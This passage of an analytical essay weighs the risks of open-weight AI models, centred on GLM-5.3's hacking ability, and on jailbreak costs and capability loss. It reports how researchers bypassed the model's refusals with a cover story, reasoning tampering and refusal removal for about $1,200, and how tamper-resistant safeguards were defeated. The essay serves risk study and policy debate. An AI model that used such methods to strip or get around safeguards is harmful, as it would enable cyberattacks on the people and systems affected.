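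The loss has at least two plausible causes. When an attacker model keeps rewording a request, the target may end up answering a different question, as in the PAIR example that drifted from piracy to open-source software. When the request or the answer is encoded, the target has to decode or encode text in addition to doing the task.

The tax can be large enough to make the jailbreak pointless. The two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried each cut Claude Opus 4's GPQA score from 74% to below 50%, while gpt-oss-20B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, scored 62% on GPQA Diamond. An attacker who used either disguise would probably have got better science answers by running gpt-oss-20B at home for almost nothing. By the formula above, any tax over 16% would have eliminated Opus 4's lead.

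But the jailbreak tax shrinks as models become more capable, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which came out a year after the paper by Nikolić and colleagues. Presumably a stronger model can decipher a disguised question and still have plenty of ability left to answer it. If so, the best hosted models also lose the least ability when jailbroken, and the attacker's choice depends mainly on how far behind the open models are.

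### How close GLM-5.3 came

The best test of this so far is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until late August to test and strengthen the safeguards, giving early access only to selected security partners.

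A month later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and had offered it only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. Both models can build exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system) without human help.

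GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview had close results in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). On ExploitBench, which uses known bugs in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain the difference. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%.

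The previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero on that second set, as did Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. This fits the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged those two models about equal in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so Z.ai went from no successes to nearly matching Mythos Preview in a little over two months.

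Anthropic's researchers also worked with the models directly. In one session, GLM-5.3 spent a day looking for bugs in a popular browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown ones and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers also gave GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version, a Chrome bug that was already known. It built an attack that worked after eight hours, and the person supervising it spent only 20 minutes on the task. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

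But Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, and GLM-5.3 compares less well with newer hosted models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at finding known vulnerabilities (the CyberGym benchmark) but well behind at exploiting them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, which Vonk summarises, found a wider gap on ExploitGym, another test of building exploits. The last column of the table gives the jailbreak tax, calculated with the formula above, that would cancel the hosted model's lead.

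| Test | Figures from | GLM-5.3 | Hosted model | Tax that cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | No lead |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) | 11% |
| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | 30% |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) | 39% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Z.ai | 130 tasks | 247 tasks (Mythos 5) | 47% |
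| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) | 79% |

The three ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 differ so much because the testers counted differently. Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. A partial exploit may be worthless to an attacker, so the cancelling tax in those rows is only a rough guide. *GLM-5.3*, a review of the release by the Italian IT firm noze, also points out that Z.ai took the American models' ExploitGym scores from elsewhere instead of running the tests itself.

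CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index and found a somewhat longer lag. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model.

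So an attacker has little reason to jailbreak a hosted model to find flaws. It could still be worthwhile for building exploits if the jailbreak works reliably and lowers the quality of the model's output only slightly.

The scores also overstate how useful the hosted models would be to most attackers. Vonk notes that Anthropic and CAISI both tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, and few attackers can get that version. The rest would have to get a safeguarded model to comply at every stage of a long attack, whereas an open model without refusals complies from the start. An attacker may well prefer a model that is several months behind but never refuses and never reports anything to a provider.

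Saxe made this argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, before GLM-5.3 came out. Saxe expects criminals to find privately run agents useful across many parts of their business, from breaking into a network to keeping access to it. On that view, average competence across these tasks could matter more than the best score on any of them.

### What the reported $1,200 pays for

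GLM-5.3 refuses plainly harmful requests, but Fasano and colleagues got around its refusals with three methods in simulated tests, running each variant 50 times. A cover story about an authorised security exercise worked in 64% of runs, tampering with the model's reasoning worked in 92%, and a copy of the model with its refusals removed complied every time.

None of these methods worked on safeguarded Claude models, but only the cover story tested the two companies' safeguards on equal terms, because the second and third methods need access that Claude's API doesn't give anyone. The tests also measured only whether the model was willing to help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites The Decoder's point that the simulation never ran any code, so it can't show whether the attacks would have succeeded.

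The subtitle of Vonk's article says that the model's "brakes come off for about $1,200", but Anthropic spent about $4,400 on 2,200 hours of GPU time. The $1,200 comes from a footnote in which Anthropic estimates that a team with previous experience would need only about 600 hours. Both figures work out to $2 per GPU hour, and neither seems to include the researchers' pay.

The model refused more than 90% of harmful requests before it was modified and between 2% and 12% afterwards, depending on the benchmark. It kept nearly all of its abilities and did no worse on science questions, so the tax described above is close to zero for this route.

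Most attackers wouldn't pay even the $1,200, because once someone has modified the model and shared it, anyone else can download it for free. Several developers put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

### A rented server is still not a gaming card

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits, its weights take up about 407 GB by Epoch's rule of 0.54 bytes per parameter, which would require 13 RTX 5090s. The Flash version has 321 billion parameters and needs about 173 GB, or six of those cards. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory could hold the compressed GLM-5.3, though the model would probably run slowly. Vonk's conclusion that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware is therefore a little too strong.

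People seem eager to run GLM-5.3 on smaller machines. By 2 September, noze had counted about 94,000 downloads of GLM-5.3, 441,000 of Flash, and 75,000 of one set of compressed versions. Downloads don't show how many people got the model to run, or what they did with it.

Renting is the realistic route for most individuals. Four H200 data-centre cards have 560 GB of memory in total, enough for the compressed weights and a good-sized cache. At $2 per card per hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures, they would cost $8 an hour or $192 a day. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker would pay about as much, $102 to $206 depending on the subject, for one universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. The jailbreak keeps working until xAI fixes it, with no daily rent, but each request still costs a query fee and may alert the company.

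A single gaming card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, roughly one-nineteenth the size of GLM-5.3. None of the results above apply to a model that small. Going by Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months, a card-sized model would match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between October 2026 and April 2027. It could take much longer to match it at building exploits, because Epoch measured that lag mostly with exams and user votes, while an exploit takes hours of connected steps in which a small model has many chances to go wrong.

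Size matters for dangerous knowledge too. FAR.AI's Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters on biology questions related to weapons. They defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on the questions × share of dangerous requests it complies with.

The safety gap is how much a model's score, its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, rises when someone removes the safeguards. Suppose a large model can answer 80% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of requests. Its score is 4%, and if removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 76%. With the same change in compliance, a small model that can answer 40% of the questions would go from 2% to only 38%. The gap also widened with model size in the real tests.

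The measure is crude. The questions are multiple choice, so a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right and would score 24% at 95% compliance. Answering exam questions is also very different from making a weapon. But the direction of the result is hard to dispute, because a model can't provide information it doesn't have. Removing refusals therefore exposes more when the model has more harmful knowledge.

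### Has anyone been attacked with one?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the alarm over GLM-5.3 goes beyond the evidence. He made this argument, which Blanco reports, on 6 October 2026. The weights had then been public for about six weeks, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert saw little public sign that anything had changed. He suspects that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights, there would have been more incidents but the world would have been more or less fine. He takes this as a reason not to ban open models.

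Lambert also says that public evidence links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic can see misuse of their models and publish reports on it, while nobody keeps records of what people do with a model at home. Even if criminals used both kinds equally, most published cases would still involve hosted models.

The lack of attributed attacks has the same problem. Suppose GLM-5.3 had a 50% chance of enabling a serious attack in those six weeks, and investigators had a 20% chance of tracing such an attack to the model and saying so publicly. There would still be a 90% chance that no attack was publicly attributed to it. Both numbers are invented, but they show how weak this evidence is. Lambert's broader observation that not much seems to have changed is better evidence, because people would notice a large wave of attacks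 even if they didn't know which model the attackers used. But six weeks is a short time for such a wave to build up, and Lambert says that he has a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer will take years.

There are a few documented cases of misuse of open models, but only some involve models run locally. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write commands for infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. A compressed model of that size fits on one gaming graphics card, but the malware sent its requests to a copy hosted by Hugging Face, which could in principle have noticed and blocked them.

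A month later the security company ESET announced it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which relied on a locally run gpt-oss-20B. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. PromptLock shows that a small local model can do this kind of work, but it isn't evidence that criminals were using one.

The clearest evidence of harm from local models concerns images. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that removes child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported that offenders were producing such material with openly available image generators on their own computers, where nobody could detect it. This misuse probably appeared so quickly because it requires only a home machine and no expertise. A home machine is not yet good enough for a sophisticated cyberattack, which also still requires expertise.

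### What a developer can do before release

Since nobody can withdraw published weights, the developer has to work out before release what the model could do if misused. Testing whether it refuses harmful requests doesn't show this. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it deliberately trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It trained one version on tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

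Even the dangerous versions of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below the ability level OpenAI classifies as high risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI decided to release it partly because of these results.

GLM-5.3 would have had trouble passing such a test on hacking, since it performed better than any earlier open model that CAISI or Irregular had seen. Z.ai used its two-week delay for safety testing with outside partners, but much of the purpose was to strengthen controls, which turned out to be easy to remove.

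Worst-case testing has two weaknesses. It measures only what people can do with the model on the day of the test, and better tools or training methods may get more out of the same weights a year later. It also compares the model with those already available, which makes each release look like a small step even though many of them can add up to a large one.

Another option is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

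Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data is a more promising protection than refusals, because an attacker who removes the model's refusals still finds little dangerous knowledge in it. But the filtered models could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models tested were also small, and larger ones may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

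Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, since writing good code requires understanding how code fails. But Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. A developer that plans to publish the weights could skip that training, though the model would then be less useful to defenders.

Tamper-resistant training tries to preserve a model's refusals even when someone retrains it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then showed that small changes to the retraining could defeat defences of this kind. Once the defender has published the model, the attacker can take as long as necessary. After what happened to GLM-5.3 within days, it would be unwise to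 release a dangerous model relying on this method alone.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these requirements. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs.

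A strong mixture of experts can stay below that line. Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token, so a model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, to take round numbers, would need

6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone notices the danger. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Its threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law prohibits publishing weights.

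Licences do even less to stop criminals. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review by Z.ai only for companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Flash's licence has no such condition.

The websites that distribute models may have more influence. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) consider how mistakes by distributors, developers and governments might contribute to an attack. A site that refused to host modified versions would make them harder to find, but it could not remove the copies people already have.

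### The case for open weights

Open models help defenders as well as attackers. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects when it announced GLM-5.3. Partners chosen by Anthropic found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. A hospital or small software company that Anthropic didn't choose can use GLM-5.3 to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can benefit defenders.

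Defenders benefit only if they act on what they find. When turning a known bug into an attack costs about $20, leaving it unpatched for a month becomes much more dangerous. Large companies can probably patch quickly enough, but an organisation with one overworked administrator may not.

Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. A law firm or a doctor can use one without sending confidential text to anyone. Other AI companies forwarded their users' requests to Anthropic, including some that contained passwords and company documents. The users who sent those would have been safer with a model on their own machines.

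Vonk is mainly concerned about who controls the models. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, raise its price or change how it behaves, and the user can do nothing about it. If the strongest models are available only to organisations that a few American companies approve, those companies decide who may defend themselves and who may do certain kinds of research. Much of the research on jailbreaks depends on open weights, including gradient search and most of the measurements of what an attack costs.

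The companies that warn about open models also compete with them. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival to Anthropic's products, and that a concern can be genuine and still serve the company's interests. The same applies to OpenAI. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement. This conflict of interest is a reason to prefer CAISI's figures to Anthropic's where they differ, though CAISI is an agency of a government that wants American companies to lead. CAISI and Anthropic agree that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model at hacking, and Z.ai's own results don't contradict them.

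A column in Lawfare, which covers national security law and policy, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that everyone will eventually have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk, and argues that governments should focus on securing computer systems. This is fairly persuasive for hacking, since the same models that find a flaw can help to fix it. But Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders about four months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download a comparable model, and that kind of delay is useful if defenders take advantage of it.

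The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A software company can release a patch overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. Filtering also looks more practical in biology, because most users would never miss the knowledge it removes. A developer could therefore reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software bugs but refuse to publish one that could help someone start an epidemic.
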